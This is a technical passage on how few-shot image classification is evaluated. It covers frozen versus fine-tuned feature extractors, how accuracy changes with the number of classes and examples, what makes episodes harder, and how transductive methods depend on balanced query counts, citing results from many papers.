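In full fine-tuning, the tester attaches the new final layer and then trains the whole network on the novel classes. This usually gives a higher score, because the features can adapt to the new task. Sariyildiz and colleagues rule it out for their benchmark because, after fine-tuning, every class has become a "seen" class for the extractor. A good score could come from the original training or from the fine-tuning, and the score doesn't separate the two. For example, a network with random starting weights, trained on all 1.1 million images in one of their groups, is an ordinary classifier and could score well without using anything learned from the base classes.

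The ImageNet-CoG paper used fine-tuning as a control to check whether the more distant groups get lower scores simply because their classes are harder to tell apart in photographs. It compared a frozen ResNet50 with versions fine-tuned separately on each group. The frozen features fell further behind as the groups became less related to the base classes. If the classes had merely been harder, the scores of both versions should have dropped about equally.

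People who want to use a model rather than study its features may care more about the fine-tuned score. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, describes linear probing as a useful diagnostic but notes that specialised tasks such as outlining tumours often require changes to the extractor. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a benchmark for recognising infrastructure in satellite data, reports both linear-probe and fine-tuned scores for each model. The linear-probe score indicates how much useful information the features hold, and the difference between the two scores indicates how much the model gains from adapting.

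Models can rank differently depending on whether the extractor is frozen or the whole model is fine-tuned. Lehmann and colleagues compared ten models both ways on segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.69, which means that about seven of the 45 pairs of models swapped places. That is a fairly modest difference, but enough to change a conclusion about two models with similar scores.

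### Adapting only the final layer, or removing it

The feature extractor can also be either frozen or adapted in episodic evaluation. MAML, a well-known few-shot method, seemed to depend on adapting the whole network. It learns starting weights that a few small updates on a support set can turn into a good classifier. Researchers disagreed about whether this worked because the starting weights allowed the network to learn new features quickly or because the features were already good and hardly changed.

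Raghu and colleagues tested this by preventing parts of the network from adapting. They trained a small network with MAML on *mini*-ImageNet and then, at test time, froze its four feature layers so that only the final layer could adapt to each episode. In a variant named ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), only the final layer adapts during training as well. In another, NIL ("no inner loop"), they deleted the final layer of an ANIL network after training and compared each query directly with the support examples, using the weighted vote from Matching Networks. They also applied this last rule to a network with random weights. The results for 5-way episodes were:

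| What adapts to each episode | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Final layer only, at test time | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Final layer only, in training and testing (ANIL) | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Nothing; comparison with support examples (NIL) | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| Nothing; same comparison with random features | 32.9% | 43.2% |

Freezing the features barely lowers accuracy with one example per class and lowers it by about two points with five. Measurements inside the network also show that nearly all the adaptation took place in the final layer. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the outputs of the feature layers before and after adaptation scored above 0.9, while those of the final layer scored below 0.5.

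In NIL, Raghu and colleagues remove the network's final layer, and the support examples replace it. In a 1-shot episode, choosing the support example with the highest cosine similarity is equivalent to using a cosine layer whose weight vectors are the support features. The NIL result shows that the final layer doesn't need training in these episodes, though the model still needs some way to connect features to the new classes.

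The random features, which serve as a control, score well above the 20% chance level, so part of any 5-way score comes from visual similarity that an untrained network already preserves. The other 15 points at 1-shot, and 19 at 5-shot, come from what the extractor learned from the base classes. Raghu and colleagues conclude that feature quality determines performance on these tests. The evidence supports that for *mini*-ImageNet and Omniglot, where the novel classes come from the same dataset as the base classes. It is much weaker for new kinds of images, and they suggested studying Meta-Dataset next.

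In *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification*, Xu, Frank and Holmes (2025) study how much a better classifier can get from frozen features. Many current models are available only through an online service that returns features, so users can't adapt the extractor, and others are too large to adapt easily. The study uses an extended version of Meta-Dataset with 17 datasets and tests every method on the same 600 episodes per dataset.

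For each query, their classifier, the MIV-head, gives more weight to the more relevant support examples of a class and combines them into a single vector for the class. It scores the class by the cosine similarity between this vector and the query. The class vector therefore changes from query to query, unlike a centroid. The head also uses features from several depths of the network and from different parts of the image, whereas an ordinary final layer gets only one summary vector.

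With a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the nearest-centroid rule averaged 63.5% over the 17 datasets. A leading method that inserts small trainable modules into the extractor averaged 73.1%, and the MIV-head averaged 75.3% without changing the extractor. On Omniglot's handwritten characters, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, the three scores were 50.4%, 66.7% and 76.5%. Adapting the extractor worked better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, where it scored 89.7% to the MIV-head's 84.7%. It also had a small average advantage with one of the other extractors.

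Raghu and colleagues found that the simplest possible rule was enough, while Xu and colleagues gained 12 points by replacing it. The results probably differ because the novel classes were at different distances from the training data. When novel classes resemble the base classes, images of the same class already form tight groups, and a centroid or a direct comparison is enough. On unfamiliar kinds of images, the groups are loose and overlap. A low nearest-centroid score there could mean that the information is missing, or that it is present but a centroid isn't enough to extract it. The MIV-head's results show that much of it was present, but not that a *linear* layer could have found it, because the MIV-head on ResNet50 has 15.7 million trainable parameters and uses features that a linear probe doesn't receive.

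### Tests without a final layer

Two other tests of unseen classes don't need the final layer because the model never has to name a class. In a retrieval test, the model takes one image of a novel class, the query, and ranks all the other test images by how similar their features are to the query's. A common score is Recall@1, the fraction of queries for which the top-ranked image belongs to the same class. On *mini*-ImageNet's novel classes, each query would have 11,999 candidates, of which 599 are correct. This is in effect a one-nearest-neighbour classifier that chooses among all 20 classes and has a label for every image except the query, so it is closer to the standard test than to an episode.

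In a verification test, the same-or-different test described earlier for faces, the model outputs "same" if the similarity between two examples exceeds a cut-off, and the same cut-off applies to every class. This is stricter than classification in one respect, because a classifier only has to put the right class nearest, whatever the distances. In the worked episode, the query (2,1) is closer to A than to B and gets the right label. But a cut-off loose enough to accept the query (3,1) as an A, at a squared distance of 5, would also accept (2,1) as a B, at a squared distance of 4. An extractor can therefore do well in episodes and still be poor at verification if the same distance can indicate a match for one class and a mismatch for another.

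## How do the number of classes and the number of examples change the score?

A model's 5-way score does not determine its accuracy with more classes. It follows from simple probability that a model that is right 79% of the time when it chooses among five classes might be right 74% of the time among a hundred, or 32%, or almost never.

### Accuracy against N − 1 wrong classes

Most of the classifiers described so far give each class a score and choose the highest. A query comes out right only if the right class outscores all N − 1 wrong ones. Let $s$ be the right class's score, and let $F(s)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn wrong class scores lower. If the wrong classes' scores are independent of one another, the probability that all of them are lower is $F(s)$ multiplied by itself N − 1 times. Averaging over queries gives the expected accuracy:

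$$A_N = \mathbb{E}\left[F(s)^{N-1}\right]$$

In *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020) let $F$ vary between queries because some images are harder than others. We can call $F(s)$ the query's *win rate*, the chance that its correct class scores higher than one randomly chosen wrong class. Slavutsky and Benjamini trace the formula to a 2008 brain-scanning study by Kay and colleagues. In *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017) proved an equivalent version.

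Suppose that the wrong classes' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the right class's scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 2. The formula then gives:

| Classes (N) | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 50% |
| 5 | 79% | 20% |
| 20 | 56% | 5% |
| 100 | 32% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 0.1% |

The feature extractor is equally good in every row.

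Raising the average win rate, 92%, to the power N − 1 underestimates accuracy because win rates differ between queries. Queries with win rates very close to 1 are still classified correctly against almost any number of wrong classes, which keeps the average accuracy up. The calculation gives 72% for five classes, which is a bit low, and 0.03% for a hundred, which is far too low.

So the spread of the win rates matters as well as their average. Here are three imaginary models with the same 5-way accuracy:

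| Model | 2-way | 5-way | 20-way | 100-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same win rate for every query | 94% | 79% | 32% | 0.3% |
| Normal scores, as above | 92% | 79% | 56% | 32% |
| Certain about 73% of queries, guesses the rest | 87% | 79% | 75% | 74% |

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ArchitectureIQ*, found something like the last row in a multiple-choice test that asks language models which training recipe will work best on a dataset. For four models, accuracy with up to ten choices roughly followed $a + (1-a)/N$, where $a$ is the share of questions that the model is certain about. This is a special case of the general formula. A certain answer has a win rate of 1, while a guess is equally likely to have any win rate from 0 to 1, which averages out to $1/N$. (Training recipes are not unseen classes, so this is only an analogy.)

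### Near misses in a 5-way episode

Going from many classes to few is much easier. Take a query in a 20-way test on *mini*-ImageNet whose right class comes second. A 5-way episode containing that query includes only four of the 19 wrong classes, so it leaves out the one that came first with probability 15/19, or 79%. In general, if there are $K$ classes and the right one outscores $R$ of the others, the query comes out right in this share of its N-way episodes:

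$$\binom{R}{N-1} \Big/ \binom{K-1}{N-1}$$

Zheng and colleagues use this count to average over every possible subset of classes without running the classifier again. For *mini*-ImageNet it gives:

| Place of the right class among 20 | Counts as correct in the 20-way test | Correct in 5-way episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | yes | 100% |
| 2nd | no | 79% |
| 3rd | no | 61% |
| 5th | no | 35% |
| 10th | no | 5% |

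A 5-way average is therefore closer to a ranking score than to accuracy among all 20 classes. A model can get most of the score by ranking the right class near the top, even if it seldom ranks that class first. A tester who has run the 20-way test with a fixed support set can calculate the exact average over all 15,504 sets of five classes without sampling any.

### Where independence fails

Both calculations require each class's score to depend only on the query and that class's own examples. Nearest-centroid classifiers meet this condition, but trained linear layers don't. Training adjusts the weights for "horse" according to which other classes are present, so adding a "cow" class changes the score for "horse". *How many faces can be recognized?* (2016) notes this problem for classifiers whose rule depends on the whole set of classes, and Zheng and colleagues include k-nearest neighbours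 and decision trees among the classifiers that fail the condition. The formula is therefore at best an approximation for a linear probe.

Some few-shot models violate the condition by design. *Memory Matching Networks for One-Shot Image Recognition* (Cai, Pan and colleagues, 2018) uses the entire support set to predict some of the network weights that process each query, so changing one class in the episode can change the scores of all the others.

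The classes also have to be drawn independently from the same population. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real class lists are often partly hand-picked, or come from dividing a larger category into smaller ones. An episode of related classes, such as five dog breeds, can be much harder than the formula predicts from randomly chosen classes.

### Omniglot with five and twenty classes

Vinyals and colleagues tested several methods on Omniglot with both 5-way and 20-way episodes in 2016, and Snell and colleagues added prototypical networks a year later:

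| Method | 5-way 1-shot | 20-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot | 20-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 41.7% | 26.7% | 63.2% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary classifier's features | 80.0% | 69.5% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Siamese network | 96.7% | 88.0% | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| Matching Networks | 98.1% | 93.8% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Prototypical networks | 98.8% | 96.0% | 99.7% | 98.9% |

(These are the versions without fine-tuning. The Siamese network is the kind described earlier, trained to predict whether two images match.)

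The ordinary classifier gives the cleanest comparison because it wasn't trained on episodes of any particular size. Its 1-shot accuracy drops by 10.5 points, to 69.5%. It would have dropped to 35% if every query had the same win rate, and to 76% if the model always classified some queries correctly and guessed at random on the rest. The actual figure is much closer to 76%.

N still affects the score after a correction for guessing. The know-or-guess formula estimates that 75% of the answers aren't guesses from the 5-way score, and 68% from the 20-way score.

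When the 1-shot test goes from 5 classes to 20, the accuracy of Matching Networks falls by only 4.3 points, but their error rate more than triples, from 1.9% to 6.2%. The Siamese network is 1.4 points behind them in the 5-way test and 5.8 points behind in the 20-way test. With only five classes, good methods all score near 100%, so differences that would matter in a larger task are easy to miss.

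### Predicting accuracy on more classes

A developer may have labelled examples of 100 people and want to know how well a face recogniser would work on 1,000. The formula suggests estimating the win rates from the smaller set and raising them to a higher power. Unfortunately, small differences near 1 become enormous:

| Win rate | 5-way | 1,000-way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 96% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99.6% | 37% |
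| 0.9999 | 99.96% | 90% |

If the right class outscores all 99 others in a trial, simple counting gives a win rate of 1, which implies that the query will never be misclassified, however many classes are added. Kay and colleagues addressed this by smoothing the wrong classes' scores into a continuous distribution and estimating the fraction of it above the right class's score. Zheng and colleagues instead fitted a curve to the accuracies measured with fewer classes.

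They tested both methods on news photographs of 1,672 people, with one labelled photograph per person. When they used 100 people to predict accuracy on all 1,672, their own method's typical error was 11.3 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the better of two versions of the smoothing method. With 400 people, the errors were 5.0 and 2.4 points.

They also trained three classifiers on printed characters from Telugu, an Indian script. These were ordinary tests on trained classes, but they show how differently accuracy can fall. The predictions come from the curve-fitting method:

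| Classifier | Actual, 100 classes | Actual, 400 classes | 400-class prediction from 20 classes | 400-class prediction from 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.1% | 98.4% |
| Logistic regression | 84.9% | 71.1% | 88.2% | 72.1% |
| Support-vector machine | 75.8% | 54.5% | 67.3% | 59.7% |

Adding 300 characters barely changed the deep network's score but lowered the support-vector machine's by 21 points. Predictions from 20 classes were off by up to 17 points. None of the three classifiers meets the independence condition, and each starting set was drawn only once, so chance may explain some of the errors.

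Slavutsky and Benjamini combine the two approaches in CleaneX. A small neural network estimates each query's win rate from its scores, and is trained until its estimates reproduce the accuracies measured on the available classes. In one experiment, which extrapolated from 10 classes to 100 using a nearest-centroid classifier on frozen image features, CleaneX had an 18% lower error than curve fitting and a 7% lower error than smoothing. On the face photographs, smoothing beat CleaneX by 38%. They also found that the choice of starting classes adds a lot of noise, which a better formula can't fix. If the first ten classes are unusually easy, the forecast will be too high.

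### A million faces

Face identification offers a direct measurement at large N. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2015), in *The MegaFace Benchmark*, put one photograph of a person into a gallery of "distractors", photographs of other people, and then searched the gallery using another photograph of the same person. This is a 1-shot test with up to about a million possible answers. (The million distractors show roughly 690,000 different people, so some appear more than once.)

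The leading algorithms all scored above 95% with 10 distractors, which gave little indication of how much scores would differ with a million. With a million, the submitted algorithms ranged from 34% to 73% on photographs of celebrities. Google's FaceNet scored 70% on this set and 75% on a second set, in which the two photographs of a person could be decades apart. Its closest rival, FaceN, scored 73% on the celebrities but only 53% on the second set.

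Verification scores hardly changed as the gallery grew. A same-or-different decision involves two photographs, so adding a third person doesn't make it any harder.

Face recognition has improved a great deal since 2015. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used portraits of 12.3 million people. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported a miss rate of 0.15% for one of the best algorithms, from the Japanese company NEC. The face recognition company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) described a NIST test on mugshots with a gallery of 12 million identities. NIST's photographs are much better controlled than MegaFace's pictures from the web, so the improvement can't all be credited to the algorithms. Still, a system can be accurate at large N if its win rates are close enough to 1.

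### Why a few examples make a noisy classifier

More classes can also mean fewer examples of each. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) analyses classifiers trained on a fixed number of examples divided equally among the classes, and finds that error follows a power law in the number of classes. In an N-way k-shot test, the tester sets N and k separately, and so can study k by itself.

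A centroid calculated from k examples is an estimate of the class's true mean, $\mu$. Suppose that each of the $d$ features has variance $\sigma^2$ within the class. The average of k independent examples then has variance $\sigma^2/k$ in each feature, and adding up the features gives the expected squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c - \mu \rVert^2 = \frac{d\sigma^2}{k}$$

With one example, the centroid is typically as far from the true mean as any other member of the class. Five examples cut the squared error to a fifth.

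*A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (Cao, Law and Fidler, 2019) examines the difference between a query's squared distances to the wrong and right class centroids, assuming that all classes have the same spread. On average, this difference equals the squared distance between the true class means, whatever k is, but it fluctuates less from one support set to another as k grows. In the paper's lower bound on accuracy, k appears only in the factor $1 + 1/k$, which multiplies the variance within classes. This factor falls from 2 with one example to 1.2 with five and 1.1 with ten, and never drops below 1. Each additional example reduces it by a smaller amount and so helps less.

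The number of features matters too. Imagine two extractors that separate a pair of classes equally well, with true means four standard deviations apart. A classifier that knew those means would score 98% with either extractor. The first extractor produces 16 features. The second produces the same 16 plus 496 that contain only noise. With centroids estimated from k examples, the 2-way accuracies are approximately:

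| Examples per class | 16 features | 512 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 58% |
| 5 | 95% | 70% |
| 25 | 97% | 85% |
| 500 | 98% | 97% |

In a 1-shot test, the 512-feature extractor scores much worse than the other one, even though it contains everything the other does. With 500 examples, the difference almost disappears. This may partly explain why DINO's features overtook the ordinary network's once the final layer had enough labels.

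Two studies of neural activity reach similar conclusions. *When predict can also explain* (2024) adds irrelevant noise to a set of features and shows that a centroid-based classifier's error rises with the noise and falls steadily as k grows. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) divides the error into two parts, both of which affect a low-k score. The first, which includes the effect of the number of dimensions, shrinks with more training examples, while the second remains however many are added.

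### Training with one k and testing with another

The number of shots can also affect the features themselves if the model trains on episodes. Cao and colleagues trained prototypical networks with different values of k and tested each one on 5-way *mini*-ImageNet episodes. These are their results for a four-layer network:

| Examples per class in training | 1-shot test | 5-shot test | 10-shot test |
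|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9% | 64.7% | 68.9% |
| 5 | 44.8% | 67.2% | 72.4% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 66.2% | 72.5% |
| Mixture of 1 to 10 | 49.4% | 68.0% | 72.3% |
| 5, then reduced to 60 dimensions | 49.4% | 68.6% | 72.8% |

The network trained with one example per class scores 9 points higher than the one trained with ten in the 1-shot test, but almost 4 points lower in the 10-shot test. The proposed explanation is that training with a small k favours tight classes, since a single example must represent the whole class, while training with a large k favours distance between classes. Consistent with this, measurements of the features showed that as the training k rose, the variance between classes shrank relative to the variance within them, and the features spread over more dimensions.

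The last row of the table supports this account. Cao and colleagues took the network trained with five examples and kept only the 60 directions in which its features varied most on the base classes. This raised 1-shot accuracy by almost 5 points and 10-shot accuracy by less than half a point, without any retraining. Much of the 1-shot penalty must therefore have come from dimensions that couldn't be estimated well from a single example.

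It is less clear whether training on a mixture of k values is a good remedy. *Semi-Supervised and Active Few-Shot Learning with Prototypical Networks* (2017) recommends it to make the model less sensitive to k. Cao and colleagues call its results mediocre, which is fair for their larger network, where the mixture lowered the score by just under a point at each k on *mini*-ImageNet. In the table above, though, it beats the matched network at one and five shots and is only 0.2 points behind at ten. It therefore seems a good choice for a model that will face an unpredictable number of examples.

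### How far more shots close the gap

In the same experiment, the network trained with five examples gained 22 points between the 1-shot and 5-shot tests, but only 5 more between 5-shot and 10-shot. The tests stop at ten shots, so they don't show where the score levels off.

The ImageNet-CoG scores given earlier cover a much wider range, using a linear layer and 1,000 novel classes. For both the ordinary ResNet50 and DINO, increasing the number of labels per class from one to 64 closed about 80% of the gap to a layer trained on all the labels. The remaining gaps were 8 and 11 points, and closing them took more than ten times as many labels.

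Even with many examples per class, a nearest-centroid classifier may never fully match a trained layer, because it can't learn to ignore unhelpful features. Raising k also doesn't turn a 5-way episode into a standard test. Even with perfect centroids, a *mini*-ImageNet query can still count as correct when the centroid of one of the 15 absent classes is closer to it than its own class's centroid.

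## Why do episodes with the same N and k differ in difficulty?

Vinyals and colleagues ran the same 5-way 1-shot test twice on full-size ImageNet photographs. The first time they held out 118 classes at random, and the second time they held out all 118 breeds of dog. In both cases they trained on the remaining classes and drew the test episodes from the 118:

| Method | Random classes | Dog breeds |
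|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 42.0% | 41.4% |
| Features of an ordinary classifier (Inception) | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Matching Networks | 93.2% | 58.8% |
| Inception trained on every class, including the 118 | about 99% | about 99% |

Matching Networks score 34 points lower on dogs and no longer beat the ordinary classifier, even though N, k, the chance level and the number of held-out classes are the same in both columns.

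The dog test differs from the random one in two ways. The five classes in an episode look much more alike, and they are also further from anything in the training data. About a dozen of the 118 random classes were dog breeds as well, but that model had trained on the other hundred or so. The model in the dog test had never trained on a dog, so it may have lacked features for telling one breed from another. Because both things changed together, nobody can say how many of the 34 points belong to each. (Holding out half the breeds and training on the other half would help, since the new classes would still be alike but would no longer be unfamiliar.)

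The photographs show enough to tell the breeds apart, so a lack of visible detail doesn't explain the difficulty. In the last row of the table, a network trained on all the breeds classifies almost every photograph correctly, although it had hundreds of labelled images per class instead of one.

Training on episodes of random, mostly dissimilar classes can't fully explain why the model did badly, because the ordinary classifier lost 28 points without ever training on episodes. Vinyals and colleagues suggest this explanation and propose training on episodes of similar classes.

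### Omniglot within and across alphabets

Omniglot has a milder version of the same problem, since the original test draws its 20 characters from one alphabet and the more popular version mixes alphabets. Lake and colleagues compared error rates on the two versions. Their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a character as a small program for drawing it and learns from recordings of people's pen strokes.

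| | Within alphabet, 964 training characters | Within alphabet, 3,856 with rotated copies | Across alphabets, 4,800 with rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% at most | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | – | – |
| Prototypical networks | 13.7% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

Most of the difference between the 13.7% and 4.0% error rates comes from the rotated copies, which quadruple the number of training classes, so it doesn't show that characters from one alphabet are three times as hard. Comparing 6.0% with 4.0% is fairer, but the model with 4.0% error also trained on 40 alphabets instead of 30 and had seen other letters from some of the alphabets in its test. Mixing the alphabets therefore probably accounts for two percentage points or less, which is up to a third of the 6.0% error.

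The number of training classes matters far more. When Lake and colleagues cut the training set to five alphabets, prototypical networks had a 30% error rate on the within-alphabet test, while BPL's error rate stayed at about 4%.

*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* later reported a 2.5% error rate on the original test, lower than that of people or BPL, after training a neural network on the 964 characters without rotated copies. When trained on only five alphabets, the same model had a 21% error rate, or 5% with rotated copies added.

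### Similar classes that seldom meet

Most few-shot tests draw their classes uniformly, which means that every set of N classes is equally likely. Two particular classes from a pool of $K$ then appear in the same episode with probability

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{K(K-1)}$$

The probability that two given classes appear in the same 5-way episode is 5.3% when episodes are drawn from the 20 novel classes of *mini*-ImageNet. It is 0.08% for the 160 novel classes of *tiered*ImageNet, so a run of 600 episodes will more likely than not never include a given pair together. In a standard held-out-class test, both classes are candidate labels for every query.

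Suppose that a pool consists entirely of look-alike pairs, such as two similar mushrooms, two similar gulls and so on. A model always identifies the right pair but can only guess between its two members. In the standard test it scores 50%. In an episode it has to guess only if the query's look-alike is also present, which gives the following scores:

| Classes in the pool | Standard test | 5-way episodes |
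|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 89% |
| 160 | 50% | 99% |

Adding more varied classes to the pool makes the episodes easier, so accuracy can rise without any improvement in the model.

A small pool of classes can limit how similar the classes in an episode are. Bennequin and colleagues point out that *mini*-ImageNet's 20 novel classes can't produce a 5-way episode of closely related classes, because the pool doesn't contain five such classes. A standard test on those 20 classes can't measure fine distinctions among five dog breeds either. It includes every pair in the pool, but its result still depends on which classes were chosen for the pool.

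### Sampling similar classes on purpose

Bennequin and colleagues had worked on commercial image recognition tasks that involve telling similar things apart, such as finding a tool in a catalogue, identifying flooring for recycling and recognising the dishes on a cafeteria's menu. The classes in the median episode from *tiered*ImageNet are less alike, as in their example of a bathtub, a cabbage, a pizza, a cardoon (a relative of the artichoke) and a schipperke (a small dog).

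They measured the difference using WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The distance between classes $c_1$ and $c_2$ is

$$D(c_1, c_2) = 2\log|A| - \log|c_1| - \log|c_2|$$

where $A$ is the narrowest category that contains both classes and the bars count images. If every class has the same number of images, this simplifies to $2\log m$, where $m$ is the number of classes in $A$. With natural logarithms, two classes that share a category with no others are 1.4 apart, and two of the 160 that have nothing in common except being an "entity" are 10.2 apart. An episode's *coarsity* is the average of the squared distances between its classes. The bathtub episode has a coarsity of 85.1. One of their fine-grained episodes has 15.8, a level that never occurred in the uniform sample.

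To get more episodes like that, they changed how the classes are drawn. After the first class, the chance of adding another is proportional to the product of $e^{-0.383D}$ over the classes already in the episode. A close relative of the first class is about 29 times as likely to be drawn second as an unrelated class. Another factor makes classes less likely to be drawn once they have appeared often, so that all 160 are used about equally.

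They tested six methods on 5,000 episodes of each kind, all with the same frozen or initial feature extractor. These are the scores for the nearest-centroid rule:

| 5-way episodes | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 65.2% | 82.8% |
| Semantic sampling, all episodes | 53.1% | 70.8% |
| Most similar quarter | 42.0% | 59.7% |
| Second quarter | 51.1% | 69.0% |
| Third quarter | 56.4% | 74.1% |
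| Least similar quarter | 62.9% | 80.4% |

All six methods lost 12 to 15 points. This experiment separates the two causes that the dog test mixed together. Both kinds of episode use the same extractor and the same pool of classes, each used about equally often. The new classes are therefore equally far from the training data on average, so the drop must come from which classes appear together in an episode.

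In an earlier study, Triantafillou and colleagues looked for a link between class similarity and difficulty in their ImageNet episodes and didn't find one. But their sampler varies the number of classes, and a narrow category contains fewer classes to sample. Episodes of similar classes would therefore often have had fewer classes, which makes them easier and could have hidden the effect. Bennequin and colleagues kept N at five, which avoids this problem.

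*Expert Training* (2020) also held N and k fixed, testing the few-shot method Meta-SGD on 5-way 5-shot episodes from the *tiered*ImageNetSketch dataset. Meta-SGD scored 67.5% on random episodes, 81.9% on episodes chosen to be semantically easy and 58.6% on hard ones.

For a test closer to their commercial work, Bennequin and colleagues used photographs of 1,604 kinds of fungus and an extractor trained on ImageNet. Even random episodes from this dataset contain related classes. The nearest-centroid rule scored 60.5% in 5-way 5-shot episodes and 17.7% when choosing among 100 species. None of the six methods reached 20% in the 100-way test. They plotted scores against coarsity for only one method, and its 5-way accuracy fell as the species in an episode became more closely related.

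### Measuring hardness from the images

Coarsity depends only on the names of the classes, so it misses anything unusual about the images themselves. Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, measure the hardness of an episode from its actual support and query images. They take a separate network, trained on ordinary ImageNet classification, and build a simple classifier from its features of the support set. For each query this gives a probability $p$ for the correct class, and the hardness is the average log-odds of getting it wrong:

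$$\Omega = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{Q}} \log\frac{1 - p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

A query with $p = 0.5$ adds 0 to the sum, one with $p = 0.8$ adds −1.4, and one with $p = 0.2$ adds 1.4. If the classifier assigns equal probability to every class, the hardness is $\log(N-1)$, which is 1.4 for a 5-way episode and 5.1 for a 160-way one. The scale therefore covers episodes of different sizes.

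In each dataset, accuracy fell roughly linearly with hardness across episodes with 5 to 160 classes and one or five examples per class. Episodes with the same N and k also varied in hardness, and the harder ones had lower accuracy. Part of that variation comes from which images land in the support set. Hardness varied less among episodes from *mini*-ImageNet than among those from *tiered*ImageNet, which has more classes to draw from.

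The network behind this measure was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include the supposedly novel classes of *mini*-ImageNet and *tiered*ImageNet. The measure therefore indicates whether a set of images is difficult for a network already trained on their classes. It is a poor guide to how unfamiliar those classes are to the model under test, which was the other source of difficulty in the dog example.

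Dhillon and colleagues also ran few-shot tests on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection. They trained on the 7,491 classes with more than 1,000 images each and drew episodes from 13,007 rarer classes. The scores below are for a final layer made directly from the average support features, without further training:

| Classes per episode | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.2% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 78.7% | 91.0% |
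| 20 | 69.5% | 84.8% |
| 40 | 60.6% | 78.1% |
| 80 | 49.2% | 70.1% |
| 160 | 40.6% | 61.9% |

The same method scored only 67.3% on 5-way 1-shot episodes from *tiered*ImageNet, where it had 448 training classes. Dhillon and colleagues attribute the higher scores to training on more classes. They have some evidence from *mini*-ImageNet, where adding the 16 validation classes to the 64 base classes raised scores by about two points.

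But the pool changed as well. Any given pair of the 13,007 classes appears together in about one 5-way episode in 8.5 million. Even in a 160-way episode, the class most easily confused with the query's own is absent about 99% of the time. Some of the 20-point gain could come from easier episodes, and a standard test on all 13,007 classes would be much harder than any test in the table.

### Equal numbers of queries

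Episodes can also differ in how many queries belong to each class, but testers normally keep these counts equal. A typical 5-way episode has 75 queries, 15 per class. Equal counts don't help inductive methods, but a transductive method, which processes all the queries together, can use them to improve its predictions. If it has assigned 19 queries to class A and 11 to class B, it can move the four least certain ones from A to B and will probably get a few more right. Outside a benchmark, the method would not have this information about class sizes.

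For example, each run of the original Omniglot test has 20 queries, one for each of the 20 characters. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* reports 97.5% accuracy when each query is classified separately, or ten mistakes in 400. When the method assigns each character to exactly one query, accuracy rises to 100%.

Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, describe how two leading methods of the time build in the same assumption. PT-MAP imposes it as a hard constraint, so that each class gets an equal share of the queries. TIM does it more gently. It averages the predicted class probabilities over all the queries to get $\hat{p}$, and rewards a high value of the entropy

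$$H(\hat{p}) = \log N - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{p} \,\|\, u)$$

where $u$ gives every class the same share and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\hat{p}$ is from it. The reward is largest when all classes are equally common. The term has a legitimate purpose, which is to stop the method from putting every query in one class.

To test what happens without equal counts, Veilleux and colleagues kept the 75 queries but drew the class proportions at random for each episode, from a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters set to 2. A class still has 15 queries on average, but with a standard deviation of about nine, so 6 or 24 would be unremarkable. They left the support sets balanced and averaged over 10,000 episodes. These are 5-way 5-shot results on *mini*-ImageNet, all with the same ResNet-18 extractor:

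| Method | Uses all queries together | Equal counts | Random proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot (nearest centroid) | no | about 80% | 80.1% |
| PT-MAP | yes | 85.3% | 67.1% |
| TIM | yes | 83.9% | 79.8% |
| Entropy-min | yes | 82.1% | 74.8% |
| LaplacianShot | yes | 82.1% | 81.6% |

PT-MAP goes from first place to last. Across all the datasets and networks, it lost more than 18 points on average, compared with about 7 for Entropy-min (Dhillon and colleagues' method) and 4 for TIM. TIM's loss was smaller partly because Veilleux and colleagues had retuned the weight of its entropy term on unbalanced validation episodes. With the original weight, TIM also lost about 18 points.

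A strict rule of equal shares should cause a drop of about that size. If the true counts are 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5, the rule forces 15 of the 75 queries into the wrong class, even with perfect features. Across the proportions in this test, forced errors average about 24% of queries. That would explain why PT-MAP reached only 70.4% even with 20 labelled examples per class, while SimpleShot reached 86.1%.

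MAML also lost 5 points in the 5-shot test, though few people think of it as transductive. Its usual implementation rescales features using averages over the query set, and those averages shift when one class dominates.

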